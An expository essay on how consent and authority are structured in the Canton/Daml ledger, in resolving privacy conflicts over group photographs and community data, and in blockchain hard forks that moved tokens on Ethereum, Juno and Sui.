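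Alice makes no decision after the first step, and the banks make none during the swap. The banks agreed to later transfers when they issued assets with a transfer choice.

### Three swaps that the rules reject

Digital Asset also works through three attempts to do without somebody's agreement:

| Attempt | Action that fails | Required | Available |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice transfers Bob's dollar to herself in his name | The transfer, at the top of the tree | Bob | Alice |
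| Bob skips the proposal, creates the agreement himself and settles it | Creating the agreement | Alice and Bob | Bob |
| Alice offers Carol's Swiss franc as if it were her own, and Bob accepts | Transferring the franc, deep in the tree | Carol | Alice and Bob |

In the second attempt, the settlement would be authorised if the agreement existed, so the only safeguard is to stop Bob from writing Alice's signature into the agreement. In the third, Alice can put her dishonest proposal on the ledger, and the attempt fails only when Bob tries to settle. Because the transaction is atomic, he keeps his dollar.

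Alice could try to avoid the last refusal by naming herself instead of Carol as the person transferring the franc. The transfer would then have the required authority, but it would break conformance because the asset's code lets only the owner transfer it. Authorisation therefore protects Carol only if the code names the right controller.

### Consent given in advance

A signatory authorises in advance the consequences of every choice in the contract. Alice's consent is narrow because her proposal covers only one euro, one dollar and one other person. Canton Network's *Authorization Model* describes a broader form of consent, the role contract. In its example, Charlie signs a contract that lets Bob send him IOUs as often as Bob likes. Each IOU needs its owner's signature, so without the role contract Charlie would have to accept each one. Charlie's consent remains in force after each transfer,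 unlike a will on a grassroots platform, which disappears once the phones have acted on it.

When Bob sends Charlie an IOU that Alice issued, authority passes down the transaction tree one step at a time. The consequences of Bob's "send" choice have Bob's and Charlie's authority, which is enough for a transfer between them. The consequences of that transfer also have the authority of Alice, because she signed the old IOU. They can therefore include creating the new IOU, which needs the authority of both Alice and Charlie.

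When one choice triggers another, the second does not inherit the first's authority. Suppose the brewery signs a contract with the bakery, and one of its choices triggers a choice in a separate contract between the bakery and the florist. The consequences of that second choice don't have the brewery's authority unless the brewery is also a signatory or a controller there. Bernauer and colleagues chose this rule so that a template's code alone determines whose authority each choice can use. They also banned code from the details that parties fill in when they use a template, because a controller could otherwise insert new instructions and run them with the signatories' authority.

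These limits still allow a party to authorise too much. In the documentation's example, an IOU can have a negative amount, which would make its owner a debtor. Charlie's role contract therefore includes one line of code that accepts only positive amounts. Without it, Bob could repeatedly put Charlie in debt with proper authorisation.

Charlie can at least end the arrangement, because he is the only signatory of the role contract and can archive it alone. If a contract has several signatories, all of them must authorize archiving it, unless its code provides another way to end it. Both the issuer and the owner sign an offer to transfer an IOU, so the owner cannot archive the offer alone. Canton Network therefore includes a choice that lets the owner cancel. Without it, the recipient could leave the offer open and accept only if the asset rose in value.

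Signing an agreement doesn't necessarily lock the asset. If Bob accepts the swap on Monday but waits until Tuesday to settle, Alice can't archive their agreement alone, but she can still give the euro to somebody else on Monday night. The settlement will then fail because the old euro contract no longer exists. To prevent this, the programmer has to lock the asset as well.

Informed consent is harder to secure. *A Formal Treatment of Contract Signature* (2020) notes that even the people who wrote a contract's code may find it difficult to understand how it could behave. The template that governs a contract may also change when its developers upgrade the software. Digital Asset assumes, for simplicity, that everyone involved always knows which template applies. But a company that signed under the old code can know about the new version without agreeing to it, and may have good reasons to refuse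 it.

*Contract-Controlled Parties on Canton*, by the software company Obsidian Systems, describes the extreme case of a party that can never submit a transaction. Other parties can use its authority only through choices in one governing contract. This could suit an escrow account, which has no wishes of its own, but a company set up this way would have consented once and could never reconsider.

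Advance consent seems too broad when the signatory could not have foreseen how a later action would affect it, or can no longer stop such actions. The brewery could reasonably sign a contract that lets the bakery start up to half an hour earlier, on a week's notice, until December. A contract that let the bakery set the timetable would also satisfy the authorisation rule, but the brewery's signature would be very weak evidence that it accepted any particular change.

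### How the ledger works when nobody sees all of it

Canton shows each party only its *projection*, the part of a transaction that concerns it. Broadly, the signatories of a contract and the controllers who act on it see an action and all its consequences. Observers see the action if it creates or archives the contract.

Alice and Bob see the whole swap. Bank 1 sees its euro pass from Alice to Bob but doesn't learn what Alice received for it. Bank 2 sees the transaction look up the dollar and then transfer it from Bob to Alice. No computer needs to hold the complete ledger.

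Each validity condition still holds under this division, but for a different reason. Consistency holds because the signatories of a contract learn of every use of it, so Bank 1 would notice a second attempt to spend Alice's euro. Conformance holds because the code gives the same result on every computer, so each party can check its own part by rerunning it.

Authorisation is harder to check, because a partial view omits who submitted the transaction. If Alice pledges Carol's franc, the transfer looks authorised to the bank that issued the franc. But the protocol also requires confirmation from the computer that acts for Carol. Even if Bob's software skipped the check, Carol's computer could still reject the transfer.

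These guarantees cover only parties that follow the protocol. If all the signatories of a contract decide to spend it twice, Digital Asset says "this is their decision". Two honest recipients could then each see one payment without knowing about the other. In the swap example, Bank 1 is the only signatory of the euro, so the euro's owner has to trust the bank, as with an ordinary deposit.

Limited visibility protects data better than a public ledger does, but it does not give each party full control over its data. Alice can send Bob a copy of a contract outside the ledger without telling the other stakeholders. Deleting information can require more agreement than sharing it. In Digital Asset's *Canton* (2020), a party that wants to replace an old log entry, for instance to remove personal data, needs the signatures of all the other participants involved in that entry. Any one of them could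 therefore block a person's request to be forgotten by refusing to sign.

### Ordering and confirming transactions

Between the parties' computers, or nodes, stands a service called a synchronizer. It consists of sequencers, which put messages in order, and mediators, which collect the nodes' answers. Canton Network's *Transaction Lifecycle* describes what happens when Bob submits the swap:

1. Bob's node runs the contract code, divides the transaction into parts and encrypts each part for the nodes entitled to see it.
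2. The sequencers give the request a place in the order and deliver the parts. They can see the recipients and the size of each message but can't read the contents.
3. Each node checks its part against the three validity conditions and approves or rejects it.
4. The mediator approves the transaction only if every required party has confirmed. All the nodes then apply the change, or all discard it.

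This resembles two-phase commit, except that a node can't abort at will, because Canton's rules determine its answer. If Alice regrets her proposal but hasn't withdrawn it when Bob accepts, her node is supposed to approve the swap. She consented when she signed the proposal, and her node's confirmation shows only that the change is still valid.

If a required node stays silent until the deadline, the transaction fails and nothing changes. A party can reduce this risk by using several nodes and setting how many of them must approve. Silence does not necessarily mean that anyone objects. Canton Network lists an exhausted traffic balance, the prepaid allowance for sending messages, as the most common cause of timeouts on the public Global Synchronizer.

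Bank 1 agreed to transfers when it issued the euro, but it must still confirm each one, so it can block them by switching off its node. The 2020 design addressed this with attestators, trusted organisations that could confirm in place of a silent party after seeing evidence that its contracts were still active. Confirmation only certifies validity, so an attestator doesn't replace the bank's original consent, but it does stop the bank from delaying its customers by going offline.

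The sequencers use a quorum to agree on the order of messages. According to Canton Network's *Ordering Consensus*, ⌊2N/3⌋ + 1 of N ordering nodes must agree, and fewer than a third may be faulty. Organisations called Super Validators operate the Global Synchronizer, and Visa (2026) said in March that it would be one of 40. If each ran one ordering node, 27 nodes would have to agree and up to 13 could be faulty.

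Super Validators also vote on changes to the network. Canton Network's *SV Governance Reference* gives the Canton Foundation, the non-profit that coordinates upgrades, the same voting weight as any other member. Alice and Bob's agreement needs the consent of every signatory, but the service that delivers their messages depends on a large majority of Super Validators. Canton Network's *Global Synchronizer Architecture* states that no single operator can censor a transaction or forge a confirmation, but a large enough group of operators could still stop a swap that every signatory wanted.

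Under the 2020 design, the parties can move a contract away from such an operator to another synchronizer, as long as everyone in the transaction is connected to it.

### Banks, clearing houses and AI agents

In 2023, Bernauer and colleagues reported that companies in finance, healthcare and supply chains used Daml contracts to process more than $100 billion a day. That figure covers several kinds of ledger, not only Canton. Canton Network (2026) announced in January that a group of financial institutions had completed cross-border loans, backed by assets on the Canton ledger, within a single day.

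On 15 July 2026, the American clearing and custody group DTCC processed real trades in digital versions of securities with more than 30 firms, using Canton and a private network of its own. It has since opened the service to clients, 20 of which had signed up by the launch. DTCC reports that its subsidiary holds more than $114 trillion of securities in custody, but this is the total, not the amount on Canton.

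Use by AI agents is at an earlier stage. *Is Your AI Truly Yours?* (2024) presents a prototype in which copyright holders license training data to the owners of AI models, and Canton hides each licence from everyone who is not a party to it. In May 2026, the GitHub user hilarl proposed a standard in *cip* (2026) that would link each agent to a Canton party and attach the agent's payment mandate to transfer instructions. That month, Autonomous Finance's *Unlocking Autonomy on Canton* (2026) announced software for automated actions under explicit grants of authority. Neither the proposal nor the announcement documents agents regularly trading for customers.

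Role contracts would suit agents well. The brewery could give its agent its own party and sign a contract under which that party may accept lorries only after six in the morning, and only for a week at a time. If the bakery's agent talked the brewery's agent into accepting five o'clock, the transaction would fail. Unlike an instruction in the agent's prompt, this limit doesn't depend on the agent's judgement.

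As on a grassroots platform, the protection fails if the agent can act as the brewery. Bernauer and colleagues treat linking a ledger identity to a real person or company as a separate problem.

### People who did not sign

Digital Asset wrote in 2020 that Canton's rules ensure that a party becomes a signatory "only voluntarily". This is true in the sense that nobody else can add a party's signature, but a signature given under threat is equally valid under those rules.

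A party that never signed has even less protection. In one of the documentation's examples, Alice pays Bob for goods with a $100 IOU that only she has signed. Bob delivers the goods, and ten minutes later Alice archives the IOU. She could do this without Bob's consent even though the contract named him as the owner of the money, and he has to pursue her by other means. The remedy is to make the owner a signatory too.

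Somebody has to think of that remedy before the contract goes into use. The programmer decides who signs, who observes and who controls each choice, much as the designer of a grassroots platform chooses the guards. The security firm Hacken warns in *Daml Design Patterns and Security Analysis* that mistakes in these roles can leave gaps in authorisation or expose data. These mistakes are hard to spot in a review and difficult to correct once contracts are live.

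Daml does not support rules that apply across the whole ledger, such as "only one lorry at five o'clock", so in the warehouse example two separate contracts could promise the same slot to different companies. The five companies could avoid this by making each slot a single contract that they all sign and that the slot's holder can transfer. They would sign one at a time, as *A Formal Treatment of Contract Signature* describes for contracts with many parties, and the last to sign would be in a strong position to demand a concession.

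Once all five had signed, no majority could remove the brewery from the contract, because archiving or replacing the contract outside its agreed choices requires every signatory's consent. But all five would also see every transfer of the slot, and all their nodes would have to confirm it, so a broken computer at the florist's could stop the bakery and the brewery from exchanging slots. With fewer signatories, the timetable would be more private and more reliable, but fewer companies would have a say in changes to the contract.

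None of this helps the neighbour, who is not a party. On a public ledger they could at least read that a lorry was coming at five, but Canton's privacy hides this from them. The companies could register the neighbour as a party and make them a controller of the choice that moves a lorry to before seven. But the five signatories could still archive the contract together and write a new one without that condition. To prevent this, they would have to make the neighbour a signatory, which would also give the neighbour a veto over any other amendment.

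## Data about several people: group photographs and social networks

A group photograph, unlike a contract on the Canton ledger, doesn't come with a list of signatories, and whoever posts it online can usually do so without asking anyone else in it. Singh argues that an agent posting a picture of its user with friends should first make sure that the friends consent. But if the people in the picture disagree, each can claim that the decision is theirs, and a rule that everyone controls their own data doesn't settle who decides.

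### Whose sovereignty?

Hummel, Braun and colleagues (2021), in *Data sovereignty*, reviewed 341 publications and found that writers used "data sovereignty" in different ways and sometimes left its meaning unclear. All the uses related to control, ownership or similar claims, made by or for claimants ranging from individuals to countries. The related term "digital sovereignty" often refers to the authority of states. Pohle and Thiel (2020), in *Digital sovereignty*, conclude that this term now serves more as political language than as a legal or organisational concept.

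Applied to one group photograph, the main meanings point to different people:

| Meaning of data sovereignty | Who may claim to decide |
|---|---|
| Individual control | Each person in the picture |
| Ownership | Usually the photographer, who holds the copyright |
| State jurisdiction | The country whose law governs the website |
| Collective authority | A community, for instance if the picture shows its ceremony |

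A law that keeps pictures on servers inside the country may strengthen the state's control, but it does not help a person who wants a picture taken down. A company that promises data sovereignty should therefore state whose sovereignty it means.

Hummel, Braun and colleagues argue in *Sovereignty and Data Sharing* that people need controllable ways to share information as well as protection for their privacy. Sovereignty over data about one person can include both. But the people in a group photograph cannot each have both a right to post it and a right to block it, because if one person may post it whenever they like, the others cannot withhold it.

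The problem extends beyond photographs, since uploading a contact list reveals everyone on it. Cambridge Analytica collected data from people who had agreed to take a survey on Facebook, and also from their friends, who had not agreed. *Limits of Individual Consent and Models of Distributed Consent in Online Social Networks* (Lovato, Allard and colleagues, 2020) cites an estimate that a person's contacts alone provide about 95 per cent of the predictive accuracy attainable for that person. By that estimate, keeping your own data private gives you little protection against prediction. A model of consent that assumes one sovereign for each resource, as Apeiron and colleagues' does, cannot represent these cases.

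### Four rules for one photograph

Social networks have generally let the uploader decide who sees a group photograph. In the 2010s, computer scientists began to design software that took into account the wishes of the other people in it. Some proposed auctions, and others had agents exchange arguments. Such and Rovatsos (2014), in *Privacy Policy Negotiation in Social Media*, proposed automated negotiation. This was slow because the number of possible compromises grows exponentially with the number of potential viewers, so 140 viewers allow 2¹⁴⁰ possible audiences. Their best shortcut gave near-optimal results quickly enough for a real social network.

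Such and Criado (2015), in *Resolving Multi-party Privacy Conflicts in Social Media*, then designed a mediator that works viewer by viewer. Each person in the picture states who may see it, and the software records a 1 or a 0 for every potential viewer. Where the entries differ there is a conflict, and nobody can see the picture until the people in it have settled the matter. The mediator estimates how willing each person is to give way and proposes a solution by three principles:

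1. If sharing would harm someone involved, don't share.
2. If it would harm nobody and matters to someone, share.
3. Otherwise, follow the majority.

If everyone accepts the proposal, the mediator applies it. If not, they have to sort it out themselves.

Suppose Nadia wants to post a picture of herself with Tom, Irene and Joel at a football match. Tom had called in sick that day. The numbers show how strongly each of them feels, on a scale from 1 to 20.

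| Potential viewer | Nadia | Tom | Irene | Joel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Their shared friends | Yes, 5 | Yes, 5 | Yes, 5 | Yes, 5 |
| Tom's manager | Yes, 2 | No, 15 | Yes, 2 | Yes, 2 |
| Nadia's running club | Yes, 12 | No, 2 | No, 3 | No, 3 |

Each rule gives a different audience:

| Rule | Shared friends | Tom's manager | Running club |
|---|---|---|---|
| The uploader decides | Yes | Yes | Yes |
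| Anyone in the picture may veto a viewer | Yes | No | No |
| The majority decides | Yes | Yes | No |
| The mediator's principles | Yes | No | Yes |

Majority rule does badly in both cases. It exposes Tom to serious harm for the sake of three people who hardly care, and it denies Nadia something she wants because three others mildly object. The mediator decides both correctly, provided it knows how strongly people feel.

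The mediator has to guess how sensitive a picture is to each person from their privacy settings. For each of a person's groups, it finds the lowest friendship rating, from 0 to 5, that gives access to the picture, then averages these ratings. If Tom admits relatives rated 4 or above and friends rated 2 or above, the picture gets a sensitivity of 3. If he also excludes his manager, the score may not change, even though he cares about that exclusion most. The mediator also considers how important the disputed viewer is to each person, which may help, but it has no information about why Tom objects.

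In Such and Criado's user study, the mediator matched what participants would have done themselves more often than earlier methods did. This is a good reason to use it for proposals, but it doesn't justify skipping the step in which Tom accepts or rejects them, because correctly predicting that he would agree is not the same as getting his agreement.

A veto suits photographs better than it suited the Sejm, because when four friends fail to agree, the picture stays unposted and they can still post it next week. Once it's posted, they can't make the manager forget it. By the earlier comparison of voting rules, someone should prefer unanimity among four to a rule requiring three votes if an unwanted change is more than three times as bad as losing a wanted one. Many people would probably consider an embarrassing photograph that bad. The veto hurts Nadia, who loses her running club because of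 three objections that hardly matter to the people who made them.

### Paying for privacy in an auction

Auctions get people to reveal how strongly they feel by making them pay. *Analyzing Privacy Dynamics within Groups using Gamified Auctions* (Aydin, Ulusoy and colleagues, 2025) presents RESOLVE, an auction game in which players bid on whether to share a picture. Each player starts with 50 credits, receives 10 more for each picture and bids 1 to 20 credits on "share" or "not share". The side with the higher total wins. Each winner pays their bid, plus a tax of 5 credits if the result would have been different without them.

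If Tom and his friends used these rules for each viewer separately, they would reach the same result as the mediator. Tom's 15 exceeds the other three's combined 6, and Nadia's 12 exceeds a combined 8. But Tom would pay 20 credits, including the tax, to keep one picture from one person, and he earns only 10 per picture. Someone who often appears in other people's photographs could run out of credits and lose the next auction, however much was at stake. A budget is a fair way to ration favours, but Tom shouldn't have to buy protection from serious harm.

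Aydin and colleagues had 40 people play 16 rounds each. The participants photographed themselves imitating emojis, and the software combined each photograph with pictures of three other people into a mock screenshot of an online meeting. Software agents placed preset bids for the other three. After the first bids, participants saw the others' choices but not their bids, and could change their own choice or bid.

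Participants reversed 36 of their 280 first choices to share (13 per cent) but only 16 of their 360 first choices not to share (4 per cent), so they were more willing to give up publicity than privacy. When they were winning, they changed their choice in only 7 of 453 cases. In 101 of those cases, they kept their choice even though at least two of the other three wanted the opposite.

The game may have encouraged this apparent selfishness by rewarding participants with lottery tickets for getting their way. The other players were software, and the researchers deleted the participants' photographs afterwards. People might give way more often to real friends, or they might be less willing to compromise if the picture was really going online.

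Aydin and colleagues also describe an earlier study in which 30 people used an interactive system to negotiate the privacy settings of connected devices. The study reported a high rate of agreement and greater satisfaction. Unlike an auction, negotiation lets people make counter-offers, but it takes more of their time.

### What people do without such software

*Photo Privacy Conflicts in Social Media* (Such, Porter and colleagues, 2017) reports a survey of 496 people who had uploaded a disputed photograph and 537 who were unhappy about one that someone else had uploaded. All were Amazon Mechanical Turk workers in the United States, and each described their most recent conflict.

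Only 6.5 per cent of the uploaders in these disputes had asked everyone first. Another 33 per cent had asked nobody and later regretted it. Of the people on the other side of a dispute, 96 per cent said that nobody had asked them. These figures exaggerate how rarely people ask, because a picture that everyone approved in advance is less likely to end in a dispute. When asked about their usual habits, about a quarter of uploaders said they asked permission.

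Only 47 per cent of the unhappy people complained. Among those who kept quiet, a third did not want to upset anyone. So silence is poor evidence of consent, even among friends, and a rule that treated it as a yes would have produced hundreds of false agreements in this survey.

About three-quarters of the conflicts ended in one of two ways. In 338 cases the uploader removed the picture, and respondents considered all of these conflicts resolved. In 441 cases the uploader or the unhappy person did nothing, and about 70 per cent of these conflicts stayed unresolved. Few people compromised, with 20 replacing the picture with another, 10 cropping it and one blurring a face. Software that just suggested cropping might therefore help a lot, even without a theory of negotiation.

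Uploaders considered 86 per cent of conflicts resolved, while people who had objected to someone else's picture considered only 54 per cent resolved. The two groups described different conflicts, so they may not have disagreed about the same events. Still, a network that asked only uploaders would probably overestimate how often conflicts were resolved to everyone's satisfaction.

### Finding the people whose consent is necessary

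The rules so far consider only the people who appear in the picture, but in the uploaders' reports, 23 per cent of complaints came from someone who did not. The complainants included a father who objected to a picture of his child, a driver who was embarrassed by his car's cracked windscreen, and a woman who was unhappy that the uploader had tagged her in a picture of a crab as a joke, none of whom face recognition would have identified.

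Language models could in principle do better, since they can read a photograph's caption and work out whose car it shows. *IDP-Bench* (Hussain, Vincent and colleagues, 2026) tested eight open models on 97 short stories about shared data such as group chats, calendars and meeting notes. Six recognised more than 90 per cent of the time that the data belonged to several people. The models did worse at naming the other people involved. The best, Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters, managed this about 80 per cent of the time, and Qwen2.5 with 72 billion parameters only 61 to 64 per cent.

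The same Qwen model judged sharing inappropriate more than 90 per cent of the time. An agent like this can refuse to post a picture, but it can't reliably ask for consent because it can't identify the right people to ask. Even its good scores are less impressive than they look, because the correct answer was always yes for shared ownership and always no for sharing. A model that gave those answers without reading the story would have scored 100 per cent.

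The models date from 2024, and newer ones may do much better. The test also covered only answers, and Hussain and colleagues cite earlier work in which performance on privacy questions did not reliably predict what a model did when it carried out a user's instructions.

### Sharing only with people who take the same care

Lovato and colleagues propose a way to protect people's data without asking everyone about every item. They call it distributed consent: users make their own sharing conditional on their contacts' privacy settings. Their simulation has three settings:

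| Setting | Who receives the user's data | Can a spying app read the account directly? |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | All contacts | Yes |
| 1 | All contacts | No |
| 2 | Only contacts with setting 1 or 2 | No |

Higher settings would follow the same pattern. A user at level N would share only with contacts at level N − 1 or above, so the user's data would take at least N steps to reach an account at level 0. A spy who can read only what level 0 accounts receive directly learns nothing about users at level 2. The spy simulated by Lovato and colleagues could also draw conclusions about people one step further away, so it might still learn about users at level 2.

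They ran the simulation on the 2005 Facebook friendship networks of 95 American colleges and universities. Two-thirds of users kept setting 0. The remaining third cared about privacy, and the researchers varied how many of them chose setting 2 instead of 1. In the strong attack, the spy controlled 1 per cent of the accounts at setting 0, which was enough to observe 90 to 100 per cent of all users under the default settings.

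A few adopters of setting 2 made little difference, but the number of observed accounts began to fall sharply once about one user in five had adopted it. When the whole privacy-minded third had adopted it, close to half of all accounts were safe, including some with lower settings whose friends had stopped leaking data. That third withheld data from the two-thirds of users at setting 0, a modest reduction of about 22 per cent (1/3 × 2/3) in the flow between contacts. Against a weaker attack, with 0.05 per cent of accounts compromised, the same adoption halved the number of observed users.

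The scheme worked much less well when everyone used two platforms and the spy could combine data from both. It protected a larger share of users than the share of data flow it blocked only if at least 95 per cent of those who chose setting 2 used it on both platforms. Lovato and colleagues therefore suggest a "consent passport" that carries a person's settings from one platform to the next.

The simulation assigned settings at random and treated all users as equally talkative and equally easy to attack. In reality, privacy-minded people probably have more privacy-minded friends than random assignment gives them, which would help them, but popular accounts may attract more attacks.

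Distributed consent is weaker than its name suggests. Nobody agrees to any particular disclosure, and Tom's choice of setting 2 would not stop Nadia from posting a picture of him. Lovato and colleagues acknowledge that users could still collect information about their contacts without consent. The scheme does reduce the pressure on people who care about privacy, who no longer have to choose between exposure and leaving the platform. But it may put pressure on their friends, who have to change their own settings or stop receiving those people's posts.

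### Withdrawing consent when copies exist

Suppose Tom agreed to the picture on Saturday and changes his mind on Monday. What he can achieve depends on where the picture has gone:

| Where the picture or its contents are | What withdrawal can do |
|---|---|
| On the original website | The website can delete the picture |
| With an agent that has not used it yet | The agent can stop, if the message reaches it |
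| Saved on somebody's phone | Tom can ask the owner to delete it |
| In a summary that an agent wrote | The operator can correct it, if the agent recorded its sources |
| In his manager's memory | Nothing |

This problem existed long before AI agents began spreading data further. A study by Such and colleagues found that people dealt with about 90 per cent of conflicts over photographs only after the picture was online, and many respondents felt that the damage was already done.

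Agents make copies of data in places their users may not expect. In March 2026, Jenkins and colleagues brought 30 experts together in Valencia to identify the hardest problems of privacy and security in agentic AI. In one of their examples, an agent gives a restaurant its user's address while trying to book a table. The booking fails and the agent tries elsewhere, but the first restaurant keeps the address, and even an atomic transaction could not undo that disclosure.

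An agent can also reveal facts that nobody disclosed. Jenkins and colleagues point out that a pet-care assistant's delivery schedule may show when a home is empty. Everyone who lives there bears the risk, even if only one person set up the assistant. Withdrawing the schedule would not erase what a burglar had already inferred from it.

The experts consider group consent and negotiation protocols necessary for agents that act for several people, but they do not specify one. If five people agree to let a meeting assistant record them and one later withdraws, deleting only that person's words may leave the notes unintelligible, while deleting everything removes a record the other four rely on. The participants could agree before the meeting how to handle a withdrawal, as Canton's signatories do when they write a way out into a contract.

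Asking for permission at every step would not work either, because people learn to click yes, as they have with cookie banners. Jenkins and colleagues suggest that an agent could ask only when it departs from its expected path, and that highly sensitive decisions could require the user to prove their identity. They also suggest processing sensitive data on the user's own device or within one institution. This seems the most useful of their suggestions for jointly owned data, because it avoids making copies that someone might later have to recall. For example, an agent could answer "Is Tom free on Thursday?" without sending anyone Tom's calendar.

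### When a community decides

These methods all start from individuals, whereas the CARE principles, which the Global Indigenous Data Alliance published in 2019, start from peoples. CARE stands for collective benefit, authority to control, responsibility and ethics. Under these principles, Indigenous peoples should benefit from data about them, their lands and their knowledge, and should have authority over how others use the data. Those who work with the data are responsible for showing how they support the peoples' self-determination, and the peoples' rights and wellbeing should come first throughout. CARE complements the earlier FAIR principles, under which researchers should make data findable, accessible, interoperable and reusable. FAIR doesn't specify who should have authority over the data.

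A dispute between the Havasupai people and Arizona State University shows why individual consent can be insufficient. In the 1990s, members of the tribe gave blood for what they understood to be diabetes research, although the form they signed allowed broader uses. Researchers later used the samples to study schizophrenia and ancient migration, and the migration research contradicted the tribe's account of its origins. In 2010 the university agreed to pay $700,000 to 41 members and return the remaining blood. It could not take back the published findings, which concerned every Havasupai, including those who had never given a sample.

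The usual standard for a people's agreement is free, prior and informed consent, as set out in the 2007 United Nations Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples. The people must decide without coercion, before the project starts and with adequate information. Under the declaration, states should seek this consent through the people's own representative institutions. Governments and Indigenous peoples still disagree about whether a refusal amounts to a veto.

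Members of a community may also disagree about which institution represents them. The company behind the Coastal GasLink pipeline in British Columbia signed agreements with all 20 elected First Nations councils along the route. Hereditary chiefs of the Wet'suwet'en, whose authority is older than the councils', refused, arguing that they, not the councils, had authority over the wider territory. Software that stored only "the community consents" would have hidden this dispute. A useful record would name the body that agreed, the procedure it followed and any rival body that objected.

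Genetic data raise the opposite problem, in which individuals consent without the community's agreement. In 2010 geneticists published DNA sequences from four San men in Namibia, with the men's consent. San leaders complained that nobody had asked the community, although the results also revealed information about its other members.

One solution is to require consent from both the council and the individual, so that the council can refuse a study but cannot give anyone's blood to it without that person's agreement. This protects members who object to a study that the council approves by majority vote. It is harder on those who disagree with a refusal. A woman who wanted to give her DNA to a study of her illness would need the council's permission, and the council could correctly object that the sample would also reveal information about her relatives.

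## Majorities that changed a ledger without the holder's consent: Ethereum, Juno and Sui

A majority of a blockchain's operators can take away tokens that someone already holds. A blockchain is a ledger that many computers keep together, and normally only someone with an address's secret key can move the tokens at that address. But the ledger is whatever those computers accept, so if most of their operators install software that assigns the tokens to somebody else, the tokens move without the key. This is a hard fork if computers running the old software would reject the new record. In that case, the chain splits in two if anyone keeps the old version going.

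### Ethereum: the money in The DAO

The DAO was an investment fund that ran as a program on the Ethereum blockchain. Investors paid in ether, Ethereum's currency, and voted on what to finance. Members who disagreed with the others could exit by using a "split" function to move their share into a separate fund, called a child DAO. On 17 June 2016, Ethereum's co-founder Vitalik Buterin reported in *CRITICAL UPDATE Re* (2016) that an attacker was calling this function again from inside a split, and so collecting the same share many times. The attacker moved about 3.6 million ether, then worth about $50 million, into a child DAO, whose code prevented any withdrawal for about four weeks.

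Meanwhile, a group of friendly hackers called Robin Hood tried to steal the money back and partly succeeded (Fortune, 2016). Developers also considered a soft fork, under which miners, who add new blocks, would have refused transactions that took ether out of The DAO and its offshoots. Many people already wanted a hard fork when Szilágyi (2016) asked for the community's views in *DAO Wars*. Developers dropped the soft fork after researchers found that it would let attackers clog the network.

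The decision on a hard fork came quickly. On 15 July the developer Jeffrey Wilcke (2016) wrote in *To fork or not to fork* that no single entity could make it, including the Ethereum Foundation, the non-profit behind much of the software. An online poll called Carbonvote would set the default in Geth, a leading Ethereum program, but users could still choose the other option. Anyone who learned of the poll's role from Wilcke's post had roughly one day to vote before it closed, about four days before the fork. Each vote counted in proportion to the voter's ether. Futurism's *The Ethereum Hard Fork is Done* put support at 87 per cent, but only about 5 per cent of all ether was used to vote.

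On 20 July the fork moved about 12 million ether, held by both the attacker and the rescuers, into a contract that repaid investors one ether for every 100 DAO tokens. Buterin (2016) reported in *Hard Fork Completed* that about 85 per cent of miners followed the new branch. The fork left earlier transactions in the record and added one transfer that the ordinary rules did not allow, so it was not the full rollback that Fortune described.

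The dissenters kept the old branch going as Ethereum Classic. Its founders called the blockchain "absolute truth" in their declaration of independence and promised a ledger free from third-party interference. The attacker kept 3.6 million tokens on that branch. Lynham and Goodell (2026), in *Privacy is Fungibility*, estimate that these were worth about $2.2 million when the attacker withdrew them around 25 July.

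### Juno: one holder's three million tokens

On Juno and Sui, holders lock up tokens with validators, the operators who maintain the ledger. The locked tokens are also called a stake, which here measures voting power, not how much a party stands to gain or lose.

In October 2021 Juno gave free tokens to people who had staked ATOM, the token of a related network, with a cap of 50,000. One holder collected tokens at 52 addresses and soon moved them all to one address. A first proposal to take the tokens failed. In March, Juno's *Correcting the gamed stakedrop* (2022), Proposal 16, called for cutting the holder to 50,000 tokens and stated that whether the holder had gamed the distribution "willingly or unwillingly is not relevant". Juno's *Unity Proposal* (2022), Proposal 20, set out how to do this, and Juno's *Vertias Proposal Upgrade* (2022), Proposal 21, corrected a mistake.

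| Vote in 2022 | Yes | No | No with veto | Abstain | Turnout |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proposal 16, 10–15 March | 40.85% | 33.76% | 3.59% | 21.79% | 70.56% |
| Proposal 20, 24–29 April | 71.23% | 17.43% | 0.07% | 11.26% | 91.05% |
| Proposal 21, 4–9 May | 97.47% | 0.51% | 0.11% | 1.91% | 63.16% |

Proposal 16 passed because abstentions did not count against it. Excluding abstentions, yes won 52 per cent of the vote, which was only 29 per cent of all staked tokens. Yes led by just under a million tokens. The holder abstained with about three million, so its no vote would have defeated the plan to take its tokens. This fits badly with the proposal's warning that the holder endangered Juno's voting system. The proposal also claimed that the holder already had half a quorum, but the vote counts suggest it had less than a quarter of one.

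The validator stakefish voted no because it worried about the precedent and about people's control of their own assets. Another validator, Polkachu, wrote in *Change Vote to "No With Veto" on Juno Prop 16* that the holder's counter-proposals were workable in principle. The holder, known as CCN, said it managed the tokens for clients. According to Blockworks' *Juno's DAO Votes To Confiscate $35M in Tokens From Whale*, it first offered to split them equally with the community, and later to distribute them to its clients after an independent audit. Voters rejected both offers, the second with 3.6 per cent in favour.

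Supporters of Proposal 20 argued that CCN was an exchange service and had never been eligible for the distribution. They no longer relied on the claim that CCN had gamed it. The proposal also covered CCN's whole balance, including the 50,000 tokens described in Proposal 16 as its "fair share".

The upgrade took place on 4 May, but a developer had pasted in the wrong address, so the tokens went to one that nobody had a key for. The community then voted to move them again, so the headline of PYMNTS's *Cut-And-Paste Error Destroys $36M in Crypto, Eroding Trust in Blockchain* was premature. Web3 Is Going Just Great's *Juno accidentally transfers $36 million in seized funds to inaccessible wallet address* puts their value at $121 million when the discussions began and about $38 million by the time of the seizure.

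### Sui: first a freeze, then a vote

Cetus is an exchange that runs as a program on Sui. According to Cetus (2025), an attacker exploited a faulty check in its code on 22 May 2025 to register very large deposits while paying in almost nothing, then withdrew other people's money. Coinlive puts the loss at more than $220 million. Blockworks' *Sui shares details on $220M Cetus exploit, vows to step up security* reports that about $162 million was still in two Sui wallets on 26 May. The attacker had converted the rest into ether.

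Validators froze the two wallets shortly after the theft, without a vote. Sui's software already included a deny list of addresses whose transactions validators would refuse. Wublock's *How Did Sui Freeze $160M from a Hacker?* quotes a commentator who points out that Cetus would otherwise have had to call 113 validators one by one. Mysten Labs, the company that developed Sui, also drafted code for a recovery transaction that would skip the signature check. After users protested, it withdrew the draft within hours, according to Blockworks.

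Five days after the theft, validators began voting on much the same idea. Under the Sui Foundation's published terms, an upgrade would let a chosen address act as each of the attacker's addresses for one specified transaction. The yes and no votes together had to represent more than half of the staked tokens, and the yes votes had to outweigh the no votes. The poll could last seven days, or close after two if the result was certain.

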